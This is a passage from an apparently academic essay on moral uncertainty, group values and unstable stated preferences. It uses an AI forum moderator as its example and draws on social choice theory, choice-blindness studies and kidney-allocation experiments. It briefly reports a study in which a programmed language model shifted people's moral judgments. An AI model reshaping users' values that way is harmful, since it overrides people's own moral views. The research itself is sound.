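These objections are convincing. The first is the most useful for a group like the forum, because it separates a change in what people do from doubt about what they should do. But Nickel and colleagues concede that the three historical cases are a narrow basis for a general theory. All three are medical, and two concern reproduction.

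The cases also widen the idea of moral uncertainty. Philosophers have often defined it as not knowing which moral theory is correct, or as any doubt about one's duty that remains once the facts are settled. Nobody in these cases was choosing between moral theories, and the doctors could not settle the facts first, because whether a patient was dead was itself in dispute. The forum's volunteers are in a similar position if they can't say whether sparing people false hope counts as protection.

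The AI moderator could itself make the forum uncertain about its values. Before it arrived, one volunteer might have replied to a post about a herbal extract with a gentle warning while another wrote to the author in private, and neither had to defend a general policy. Once they have to instruct the moderator, they may discover that none of them knows what the policy should be. In the historical cases, too, uncertainty began with people who had to decide whether and how to use the technology. Nickel and colleagues found that people further from the users took positions more and tried less to work out what to do. So the volunteers may be uncertain about the policy while members who never moderate are quite sure of it.

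### Members who are sure but disagree

Suppose half the members are certain the forum should remove the post, and the other half are certain it should not. The forum has no settled policy, even though no member is in doubt. Disagreement among members is easy to confuse with uncertainty in each member's mind because common ways of summarising answers hide the difference.

For example, the volunteers might ask six members how confident they are, from 0 to 100, that removing the post would be right. In a forum that shares a doubt, the answers could be 40, 45, 50, 50, 55 and 60. In a divided forum they could be 5, 5, 5, 95, 95 and 95. The average is 50 in both:

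$$\frac{40+45+50+50+55+60}{6} = \frac{5+5+5+95+95+95}{6} = 50$$

The standard deviation of the answers is about 6.5 in the doubtful forum and 45 in the divided one, so anyone who looks at the individual answers can tell the two forums apart. But a forced choice between removing the post and leaving it up would hide the difference, since both forums would split about evenly. Asking again might reveal it, because members of the divided forum should repeat their answers while about half of the doubtful members would change theirs.

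Even the 0-to-100 scale works only if the question is about confidence. If the volunteers asked how much weight openness should have against protection, a member who was sure the two count equally would answer 50, and a member who had no idea might too.

In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List calls a summary of this kind an aggregate attitude, and stresses that a group has one only relative to a rule for combining its members' answers. If a seventh member joins the divided forum and answers 95, the average rises to about 56, but the median, or middle answer, jumps from 50 to 95. A developer who reports the average will describe the forum as slightly in favour of removal, while one who reports the median will describe it as almost certain.

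Pooling answers over time can produce the same illusion. In *Value Change and Technological Design*, Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) distinguish a conflict between values from a change in values. In one of their examples, many people at first wanted social media platforms left largely unregulated for the sake of free speech, but truth and preventing harm later became guiding values as well. If the forum's members had moved from openness to protection over ten years, a dataset from the whole decade could show an even split that never existed on any one day.

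People who are in doubt also argue differently from people who merely disagree. Nickel and colleagues count an argument as moral inquiry only while the participants belong to a continuing conversation in which they might still reach consensus. Mere disagreement doesn't require this. They tentatively suggest that social media often bypasses inquiry, because people discuss values within their own group and only clash with outsiders. This is in tension with their claim that whenever moral routines are disrupted there is "always a moment of moral uncertainty", but it is still a useful warning for the forum. Members who are in doubt together can benefit from looking for a better idea, such as a separate area for unproven remedies, but if they have split into two camps that no longer listen to each other, they may need a procedure that both regard as fair before any new idea can help.

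### Settled members whose views don't combine

A majority vote looks like such a procedure. Suppose the forum adopts a rule to remove a post if and only if the post is likely to harm readers and the forum has a duty to protect adult readers. Three volunteers apply the rule to the post about the herbal extract.

| Volunteer | Is the post likely to harm? ($P$) | Is there a duty to protect adults? ($Q$) | Remove the post? ($P \wedge Q$) |
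|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each volunteer has reasoned correctly and has no doubts. Yet the majority accepts both conditions and rejects removal, which contradicts the forum's own rule. Legal scholars noticed this problem, called the discursive dilemma, in courts where several judges decide connected questions, such as whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) also gives a more extreme version. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device, and each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. A majority accepts each premise, but all three employees reject the sacrifice because each rejects a different premise.

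A developer could therefore get opposite instructions from the same three volunteers. If she asks them about the two conditions and applies the rule to the majority answers, the moderator will remove the post. List and Pettit call this the premise-driven approach. If she asks them only about removal, which is the conclusion-driven approach, the post will stay. She could also keep the verdict against removal and overrule the majority on one of the conditions, but she couldn't determine which one from the votes.

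It would be natural to blame majority voting and look for something better. List and Pettit proved that the problem is much more general. They assume at least two people and a set of connected propositions that includes $P$, $Q$, $P \wedge Q$ and the negation $\neg(P \wedge Q)$. Each person's judgments are complete (she accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from what she accepts). Judgments are all-or-nothing, with no degrees of confidence. List and Pettit then place three conditions on any procedure that turns the members' judgments into a group's judgments:

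- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of such personal judgments.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if the members swap their sets of judgments with one another.
- **Systematicity:** if exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group gives both the same verdict, and verdicts depend on the members' judgments in the same way in every case.

The theorem is that no procedure satisfying all three conditions always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

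The table above shows why for three people. Two volunteers accept $P$, two accept $Q$, and two accept $\neg(P \wedge Q)$. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must treat these three propositions alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because $P$ and $Q$ entail $P \wedge Q$. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept $P \wedge Q$, which entails $P$, a proposition it has rejected. This reasoning doesn't depend on majority voting, so a two-thirds rule or any other threshold wouldn't help.

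List and Pettit discuss which conditions a group can give up to avoid this problem. It can relax universal domain if its members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, majority voting then gives consistent results, because the group adopts the judgments of the person in the middle. A, B and C can't be lined up this way in any order. If A stands in the middle, for example, then A, the only supporter of removal, has an opponent on each side.

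The forum could also relax anonymity and let a lead volunteer decide, perhaps only when a contradiction arises. It could relax systematicity by voting on the two conditions and deriving the rest, but then it would have to agree on which questions come first, which people often disagree about. Finally, it could leave some questions open. List and Pettit cite a result that requiring a majority of more than $(k-1)/k$ prevents inconsistency when there are $k$ propositions to decide. Here $k$ is 3, so a proposition needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which means unanimity with three volunteers. The volunteers don't all agree on any of the propositions, so the forum would have no view on harm, duty or removal.

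List and Pettit acknowledge that systematicity is the condition most open to doubt. It requires a group to ignore the fact that some of its judgments are reasons for others, and many groups would be right to reject it. The theorem also does not imply that contradictions are common, since it concerns what a procedure can guarantee for every possible combination of views. But a group that avoids contradictions by giving some questions priority has made a decision that nobody could have inferred from its members' answers.

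Individual rankings can also fail to combine into a single group ranking. Suppose A, B and C now rank all three actions open to the moderator. A wants the most protection, so A ranks removing the post first, adding a warning second and leaving it alone third. B thinks adults should see the post with a warning, and would rather leave it alone than remove it. C thinks the post is harmless and would leave it alone, but would rather remove it quietly than embarrass its author with a public warning.

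| Volunteer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Remove | Add a note | Leave up |
| B | Add a note | Leave up | Remove |
| C | Leave up | Remove | Add a note |

A and C prefer removal to the note, A and B prefer the note to leaving the post up, and B and C prefer leaving it up to removal. Each action therefore loses to another by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. If the volunteers vote on two actions and then put the winner against the third, the order of voting decides the result, so whoever sets the order in effect chooses the policy. If the first vote is between the note and leaving the post up, the final result is removal, but if the first vote is between removal and the note, the post stays up.

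A cycle needs at least three options. In a 2004 companion paper with the same main title, List and Pettit recall Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, which shows that majority voting is the only procedure that meets a set of attractive conditions when there are just two alternatives. But a developer who trains a reward model on many two-way comparisons can still run into a cycle when she combines them. A single reward model fitted to the pooled answers behaves like a Borda count, which gives each action three points on these rankings. The model would therefore give all three actions the same score, just as it would if the volunteers were indifferent.

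### No joint commitment

Now suppose the volunteers do agree, and every one of them puts protection first in a private poll. Whether the forum then has a settled value depends on what it means for a group to value something.

The simplest answer is that a group's attitudes are the sum of its members' attitudes. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that we speak metaphorically when we attribute attitudes to groups, and that saying the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives a matching account of belief, in which a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. On this view, the poll is enough to establish that the forum values protection.

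The philosopher Margaret Gilbert disagrees. Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, argued that such "summative" accounts don't fit our ordinary understanding of group belief, and she later extended her alternative to values. On her account, the members of a group share a value when they are jointly committed to believe, as a body, that something has that value. Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, sets out how people come to be committed in this way:

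1. Each person openly expresses readiness to enter the commitment with the others.
2. It is common knowledge among them that everyone has done so. When Bob asks "Shall we dance?" and Lily answers "Yes! Let's", nothing more is needed.
3. They are then committed together. Normally no one can cancel the commitment alone, whereas someone who has made a personal decision can simply change her mind, as can someone who has made a commitment in Chang's sense.
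4. Each gains the standing to demand that the others comply and to rebuke them if they don't.

A group believes something "as a body" when its members act together as a single believer would. Żełaniec (2015), in *Augur Augurem Videns... Belief and Make-Believe in Social Life*, discusses Gilbert's example of John and Doris, who are jointly committed to believe that Doris will recover from an illness. They don't have to believe it privately, but neither may flatly deny it in front of the other.

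On this account, the volunteers' poll does not establish a shared value, because they have each reported a private opinion and none has made a commitment with the others. If one of them leaves the herbal-extract post up tomorrow, the rest may be disappointed, but they can't complain that she has gone against what they stand for. They might instead meet and explicitly agree to stand for openness, even though each privately leans towards protection. The forum would then have a shared value that a confidential survey of its members would not reveal.

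Gilbert's main argument is about the right to rebuke. Anyone who makes an agreement can be rebuked for breaking it, whatever the agreement is about, and she thinks the most plausible source of that right is a joint commitment. Adding up private attitudes doesn't seem to produce it. A sceptic could answer that the right comes from the promises people make to each other or from the reliance they invite, so her argument is stronger against Quinton than against individualist accounts in general.

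List defends the latter kind of position. Besides aggregate attitudes, he recognises common attitudes, which every member holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe everyone holds, and so on. He argues that these can explain how people coordinate, and that there is no need to introduce a "plural subject" for every joint action. Gilbert replies that "plural subject" is only a label for people who are jointly committed and does not imply a new centre of consciousness. List also recognises corporate attitudes, which belong to a group organised well enough to act as an agent in its own right, such as a court or a company. So he accepts Quinton's view for opinion polls but not for every group.

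Other critics doubt that joint commitment captures what it is to value something. Żełaniec points out that Gilbert's account seems to allow a collective belief that no member holds, and asks whether this would be anyone's belief or only make-believe. In *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue*, De Vecchi (2015) objects that Gilbert treats a value as just another object of belief, and so neglects what is special about sharing a value such as solidarity. These criticisms have some force, because a forum that had merely agreed to talk as if it cared about the newly diagnosed might drop the policy once it became inconvenient.

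There is good evidence, though, that a group can act on a value that few of its members endorse. *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) discusses female genital cutting in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, where the practice is widespread but surveys find low support for it. People may follow a norm because they wrongly think that others approve of it and will punish anyone who deviates, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. This counts against simply adding up private attitudes to find a group's values, but it doesn't establish Gilbert's account, since false beliefs about other people explain the behaviour without any joint commitment. On the forum, every volunteer might leave risky posts up because she wrongly believes that the others prize openness. Their behaviour would then suggest that they prize openness, even though a private survey would suggest that they don't.

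Gilbert's account is harder to apply to the wider membership, because thousands of readers will never openly express to one another their readiness to commit. But she does allow a group to commit itself to letting some of its members decide, as when Jane tells her husband to choose where they go and he agrees. The volunteers could speak for the forum if the members had accepted them in that role; otherwise, the volunteers' agreement binds only themselves.

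These conditions can occur together. For example, the volunteers may be in doubt while the members are divided and neither group has agreed on how to decide.

| Condition of the group | Sign of it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Members share a doubt | Individuals report that they are unsure, and they try out different answers together | Inquiry that yields a value, concept or policy the members accept |
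| Members are sure but disagree | Confident answers cluster at opposite ends, and people repeat them when asked again | Persuasion, perhaps through deliberation, or a decision procedure that both camps accept |
| Members are settled but the group's view is undefined | Each member is consistent, but majorities contradict one another or the result depends on the order of voting | Agreement on how to combine views, such as which questions to vote on first or who decides |
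| Members have made no joint commitment | Members may agree in private, but none has the standing to hold another to the value | Open expressions of readiness that everyone knows about, or acceptance of someone's authority to decide for the group |

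## How stable stated preferences are

Asking members the same question twice can distinguish a forum whose members are all unsure from one split into confident camps, but only if members who have a view give the same answer both times. Suppose a member says on Monday that the post about the herbal extract should stay up, and on Thursday that it should come down. She may have changed her mind, misread the question, or had no view until somebody asked.

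### Preferences made in the asking

Psychologists use the term "preference construction" for forming a preference while answering a question or making a choice. Paul Slovic gave the idea its best-known statement in 1995, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) summarises his view and the evidence around it. On this view, people build a ranking of options from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than carrying a complete one in their heads, so a different question can produce a different ranking.

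Preference reversals are the classic evidence that stated preferences depend on how people are asked. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people chose option A over option B but rated B higher when they rated the two separately. If they had been reporting an existing ranking, both methods should have given the same order. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that wording matters too: people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent.

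Some answers may not express even a constructed preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found very low correlations on several issues. He concluded that many respondents had no stable attitude to report. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people seem to give them to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference still carries some information, because it shows which considerations matter to a person when she has them in mind, whereas a non-attitude carries none.

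Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that constructed answers can look very orderly. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. They asked the students whether they would buy each product for the dollar amount formed by the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. A random device chose which of the two answers would count towards a real sale, so the students had a reason to answer carefully. Students with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For the keyboard, students in the top fifth of numbers offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet the students ranked related products consistently, with more than 95% valuing the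 keyboard above a cordless trackball.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student whose number ends in 25 might be willing to pay between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. Since $25 falls inside both ranges, neither range determines whether she buys at that price. If she happens to say yes to the average wine, she sets a precedent, and she will value the rare wine at more than $25 as well. Her later answers will be consistent, as if they came from a settled taste, even though her first answer was largely arbitrary.

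Buyers may not know how much they will enjoy a product, so a further experiment used something people could sample in full. The researchers played 132 participants, mostly students, a 30-second high-pitched scream. They asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and mentioned no price to the rest. All the participants then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, over nine trials with real money. Those who had been asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those asked about 10 cents and 44 cents for those given no price. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same researchers, reports three studies in which some people did not know whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it.

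These experiments were about prices, and people have little practice at putting a price on a scream, so the results shouldn't be applied directly to moral questions. The students were also much more consistent in how they ranked the products than in the prices they gave. Similarly, a member of the forum could be certain that a post telling diabetics to stop insulin is worse than one praising ginger tea, but have no idea how many units of openness one unit of protection is worth. The anchoring results therefore give more reason to doubt people's value weights, the numbers that set how much one value counts against another, than their easy comparisons. The post about the herbal extract requires a hard comparison, and a member's answer depends on those weights.

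### Defending an answer one did not give

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a trick clipboard to test whether people recognise their own moral answers. The experimenters stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the news, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight crime. When a participant folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck there and exposed their opposites underneath. The ratings did not change, so someone who had strongly agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain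 three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

Participants corrected 47% of the reversals of their answers, either immediately or during the debriefing. About 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer at least once. Undetected reversals moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed nearly a third of the reversals of ratings of 1 or 9. Participants who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals. Politically active participants noticed them more often, but only on the current issues.

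Hall and colleagues are reluctant to say that an attitude a person will reverse within minutes was never real, because this would imply that half the Swedish public has no view on the most prominent moral questions of the day. They suggest that the results may partly reflect an openness about complicated questions that people would be wrong to give up. A more modest explanation is that the participants saw their own handwriting next to a statement and trusted it over their memory, and that most people can find something to say for either side of a hard question. The experimenters did not ask the original question again, so they did not show that the participants would have answered it differently. They did show that a fluent justification is weak evidence that the speaker held the view before giving it.

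When people defend an answer they didn't give, the effects may last. The Choice Blindness Lab at Lund University, where this research began, reports that people adjust their later preferences to fit what they believe they chose.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran the experiment on the kind of task that developers use to train language models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and justified their choices. Four times each, the justification page showed the response they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. They failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is "the morning star" that mentioned the planet Venus. When shown the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Forgetfulness may explain much of this, since the texts were unfamiliar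 and participants couldn't see both at once. The study is also small and has a single author. But it suggests that developers can't rely on written justifications to catch choices that people didn't mean.

### Discovery through practice

The economist Charles Plott proposed a more optimistic account in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. He held that people have consistent preferences but may not know them well at first, so their early choices are often impulsive or erratic. He argued that their choices come to match those preferences once they have practice, feedback and a reason to care about the result. On this view, survey answers are unstable mostly because people are asked before they have had enough of that experience.

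Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe two extreme views, one that people already have preferences and the other that they construct them. They say most researchers hold a position in between and expect construction mainly from people with little experience. The two accounts are therefore hard to tell apart, because both allow answers to settle as people gain experience. But a person discovering a preference should arrive at the same one whichever question she started with, while the starting question may permanently affect a preference she is constructing.

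The scream experiment is a fair test of Plott's view, since the participants had sampled the sound, chose repeatedly and received real money. Ariely and colleagues report that experience did not reduce the influence of the first price. Plott could reply that nine trials are too few, but the result is still a problem for his view because the participants' answers were orderly enough to look like discovered preferences.

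A further problem for the hypothesis is that people often practice making moral choices without getting feedback. Someone who keeps buying wine finds out whether she likes it, but someone who keeps choosing between imaginary patients never sees the results of her choices. A forum volunteer may get slightly more feedback, since a member who tried the herbal extract might tell her how it went, but most readers of a post never report back. Moral practice may still help a person notice a consideration she had overlooked. It is less clear that it can correct her if she gets used to overlooking it.

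### The first kidney studies

The most detailed evidence on repeated moral questions comes from Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024). In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, they asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested. Each participant had up to ten sessions of 60 pairs over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

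In one of the contested pairs, the first patient would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependents and is a normal weight, but has waited five years and could work ten hours a week after the operation. The second would gain 20 years, has one dependent and is overweight, but has waited seven years and could work 30 hours. Across all sessions, participants chose the first patient 63% of the time.

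The researchers measured how steady each person was by her response stability:

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{number of times she gave her more frequent answer}}{\text{number of times she saw the pair}}$$

Response instability is 100% minus stability, so a participant who chose the first patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80% and an instability of 20%. Average stability was 99% or higher on the uncontroversial pairs, and between 86% and 88% on the three controversial pairs in the larger study. The paper's abstract gives average instability on controversial pairs as around 10–18%, while its discussion gives 10–15%, which fits the results for individual pairs better. Only five of the 52 participants in the larger study were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

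These percentages represent more inconsistency than they seem to. Stability can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would score about 62% on average, because luck would usually favour one side. Her instability would be 38%, so a person with 20% instability is about halfway to answering at random. With 20% instability, a person gives one answer eight times and the other twice, and two of those ten answers picked at random would conflict 36% of the time. A developer who surveys people only once gets one answer from each person and can't tell whether it is that person's usual one.

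Carelessness does not explain the changes very well. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice in a window that named the patient about to get the kidney, and they went back less than 2% of the time on any repeated pair. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On one contested pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average to give the unusual answer and 9.1 seconds to give the usual one.

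The difficulty of a comparison explains more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score every patient's priority. On the contested pairs, people's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were close together, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap in scores. This makes a person's values harder to learn, because close cases are the most informative about where her preference switches from one option to the other. Wu's experiments with training data show how damaging errors in close cases can be. Reversing the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest difference in score nearly destroyed what two reward models had learned, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact.

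The researchers also looked for changes in how people decided, beyond the six repeated pairs. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice. Across all possible pairs of patients, models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time and models of different people 73–75%, so two sessions from one person were only slightly more alike than sessions from different people. The researchers also simulated a participant who always followed a fixed set of rules, and models fitted to that participant's sessions still agreed only 88–89% of the time. More than half of the apparent inconsistency would therefore have appeared even in a perfectly consistent person, because 60 answers are too few to recover the rules exactly. The remaining gap of seven to nine points is a better estimate of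 real change or noise, though a different set of rules might have given a different baseline.

### The larger kidney study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with many more people. They recruited 1,410 participants for five sessions of 60 comparisons, about 45 hours apart. The patients now had eight features, including child dependents, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the organ. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

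On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and they were steadiest on the two easiest pairs. The paper uses the same formula for response stability as before, but wrongly describes it as the share of answers that deviate. People were less stable when their fitted weights put the patients close together, when they drew on more features, and when they took longer to answer. The first link might be partly an artefact, because people who answer erratically tend to get small fitted weights, which make every pair look close. But Boerstler and colleagues also found this link in the earlier study, where they rescaled each person's weights to a common size, which removes that effect.

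Keswani and colleagues define model stability as the agreement between models fitted to two of a person's sessions, corrected for chance:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the two models choose the same patient, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6. Correcting for chance agreement does not remove the error from fitting a model to only 60 answers, so a value below 1 doesn't show that the person changed.

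The trend over time is better evidence, because fitting error should affect sessions two days apart and sessions a week apart equally. The correlation between model stability and the time separating two sessions was −0.12. The paper's text describes this correlation as positive, but the researchers' conclusion requires a negative one, which means that the models agreed less as the gap grew. The correlation is also weak, accounting for less than 2% of the variation.

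To see whether people changed in different ways, the researchers split the participants into four groups at the median of each kind of stability.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | Participants | How they decided over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and came to rely more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed in the same way |
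| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and the weights on them moved a good deal |

The dividing lines are medians, so about half the participants had to fall on the unstable side of each, however steady they were in absolute terms. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and how far the last group's weights had moved. But they measured total movement since the first session, which can only go up, so even weights that changed at random would have produced a positive correlation.

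How well a model could predict a person's answers depended heavily on which group she belonged to. The researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everybody's answers together, the gap was only 5 points, but it predicted every group less accurately than the small network did. In three of the four sessions the researchers trained on, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as the number of questions between them and the training session increased.

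These errors are a problem for predicting choices, but they don't show that the model is wrong about the person's preferences. If she departs from her usual answer 20% of the time for no discernible reason, even a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time.

Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and formed the sample, and only 132 completed all five. People who return for another 60 comparisons are probably more conscientious than those who don't. If so, the true instability is higher than the reported figures, but the researchers can't confirm this from their data. Those who finished took a little over eight days on average, which is a short time for a moral outlook to change. The participants were also lay people deciding about imaginary patients. Transplant doctors, who have had to defend such decisions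 to colleagues and families, might answer more steadily or waver for different reasons.

Some people also change their answers to moral questions that don't involve kidneys. In a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, cited by Boerstler and colleagues, 8–20% of participants changed their verdict on whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save more.

### What a changed answer shows

Suppose one of the forum's volunteers judges the herbal-extract post twice a session for five sessions, answering "leave" (L) or "remove" (R). Two possible records are:

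- LL, LL, LR, RR, RR
- LR, LR, LR, LR, LR

Response stability is 50% for both volunteers because the formula ignores the order of the answers. But the second volunteer contradicts herself within every session, which is hard to describe as moral change. She may be careless, indifferent between the options, or torn by a hard choice. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who is indifferent has a stable view even though her answers vary, and they recommend modelling indecision explicitly.

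The first record looks much more like a change of mind, but it could have several other causes. The volunteer may have found the task tedious by the third session and started considering only the risk of harm. Practice may have taught her that she cared most about harm. She may have read a message from the family of someone who gave up treatment. If she had no view, the record could also be due to chance.

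Keswani and colleagues face this problem with the participants who came to rely on fewer features. If they were tired, a system should learn from their early answers, when they were still considering everything. If they were forming a clearer preference, as Plott's hypothesis would suggest, it should learn from the late ones. Ordinary fatigue seems the less likely explanation, since people had about 45 hours to recover between sessions of about 22 minutes, but boredom could easily have lasted. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't reveal why someone changed, and they call for data on people's reasons. That is sensible, but in the choice-blindness experiments people readily gave sincere reasons for choices they had never made.

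Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting unstable answers by type before training on them. A person who rates the same item differently at different times may have a non-attitude, and one whose rating depends on the wording may have constructed a preference on the spot. In PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot responses on a range of subjects, they found 44 cases in which someone gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors in doing the task, and one as a genuine but unformed view.

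These proportions don't measure how common instability is, because the researchers chose the cases for being inconsistent. They also used judgment to sort the cases. They mostly separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences by asking whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about, so a greeting was likely to be classed as a non-attitude. Their evidence from harm ratings in a second dataset, PluriHarms, is stronger. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a rewording of it at 0.

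Such instability may not average out across a group. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be due to the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The consistent raters were not necessarily right, either. But a developer who discards inconsistent answers as noise could end up with a stricter system than the whole group would have chosen.

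An experiment can reveal more about why preferences change than a record of choices can, if it introduces a possible cause at a known time. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind that lasted three weeks, longer than either kidney study. Participants first judged a set of moral dilemmas alone. A week later, some of them discussed 20 dilemmas with a language model that the researchers had programmed to take a moral position. Two weeks after that, all participants judged the dilemmas alone again. If a shift appeared only in those who had talked to the model and lasted until the final session, it would be hard to explain as noise or boredom. It would still be unclear whether the model had helped people recognize their values or persuaded them to abandon them.

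Steady answers also call for some caution, because a volunteer who gives the same verdict on the herbal extract ten times may be treating her first verdict as a precedent, as the students did with their prices. The kidney data contain a hint of another problem. Keswani and colleagues asked the people who finished all five sessions how much each feature had mattered, and compared their replies with the features that best predicted their choices. On one of three measures, the mismatch was largest among those who had answered the repeated pairs most consistently. These participants relied on very few features but said that more had mattered. The difference between groups was only just statistically significant, and the other two measures showed none. If the difference is real, a system that copied these people's choices would apply a simpler rule than the one they believed they were following.

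## Why false certainty about values does harm

A moderator trained on a volunteer's answers will have a firm policy on herbal-extract posts whether or not she had one. False certainty is treating an unsettled value as if it had one known content and weight. It can look harmless, since the moderator has to do something with every post. The argument that it does harm runs as follows:

1. AI systems give definite answers to moral questions on which people hesitate.
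2. Where people have not settled how much a value counts, something else supplies the missing weight, such as the wording of a question, the developer or chance.
3. Acting on a weight from such a source is costly if people later settle on a different one.
4. A system's firm answers can change what people value, which makes the mistake harder to notice.
5. So systems that treat unsettled values as settled do harm, and some of that harm is hard to detect.

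Experiments bear directly on the claims about hesitation and wording. The claims about cost and influence depend more on models and philosophical argument.

### Systems commit where people hesitate

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models kidney questions like those in the stability studies. Each of the 14 questions describes two patients by age, drinking and number of dependents. Nine of the pairs differ in a single feature, and five involve a trade-off. Each model answered the full set 60 times. When people answered the same questions in an earlier study, 17.3% of their answers went against the majority choice. For the eight models compared, the figure ranged from 0.2% (Llama 3.3) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku).

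An obvious objection is that 60 runs of one model are more like one person answering 60 times than like 60 people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that anyone who deploys such a system will query it repeatedly, so its spread of answers ought to match the population's. That is fair, but it supports a claim about disagreement between people, not about each person's uncertainty. The human figure would also be about 17% if nobody hesitated and one person in six held the minority view on every pair. The stability studies found people almost perfectly steady on uncontroversial pairs, so a typical participant may have been as steady as the models on most of these 14.

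The researchers' next experiment is better evidence because it let respondents report indecision by choosing to flip a coin. People chose this option at fairly similar rates across the pairs, but the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less than people. Flipping a coin may seem a frivolous way to allocate a kidney, so the researchers also tried options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". The wording affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash somewhat, but indecision remained rare.

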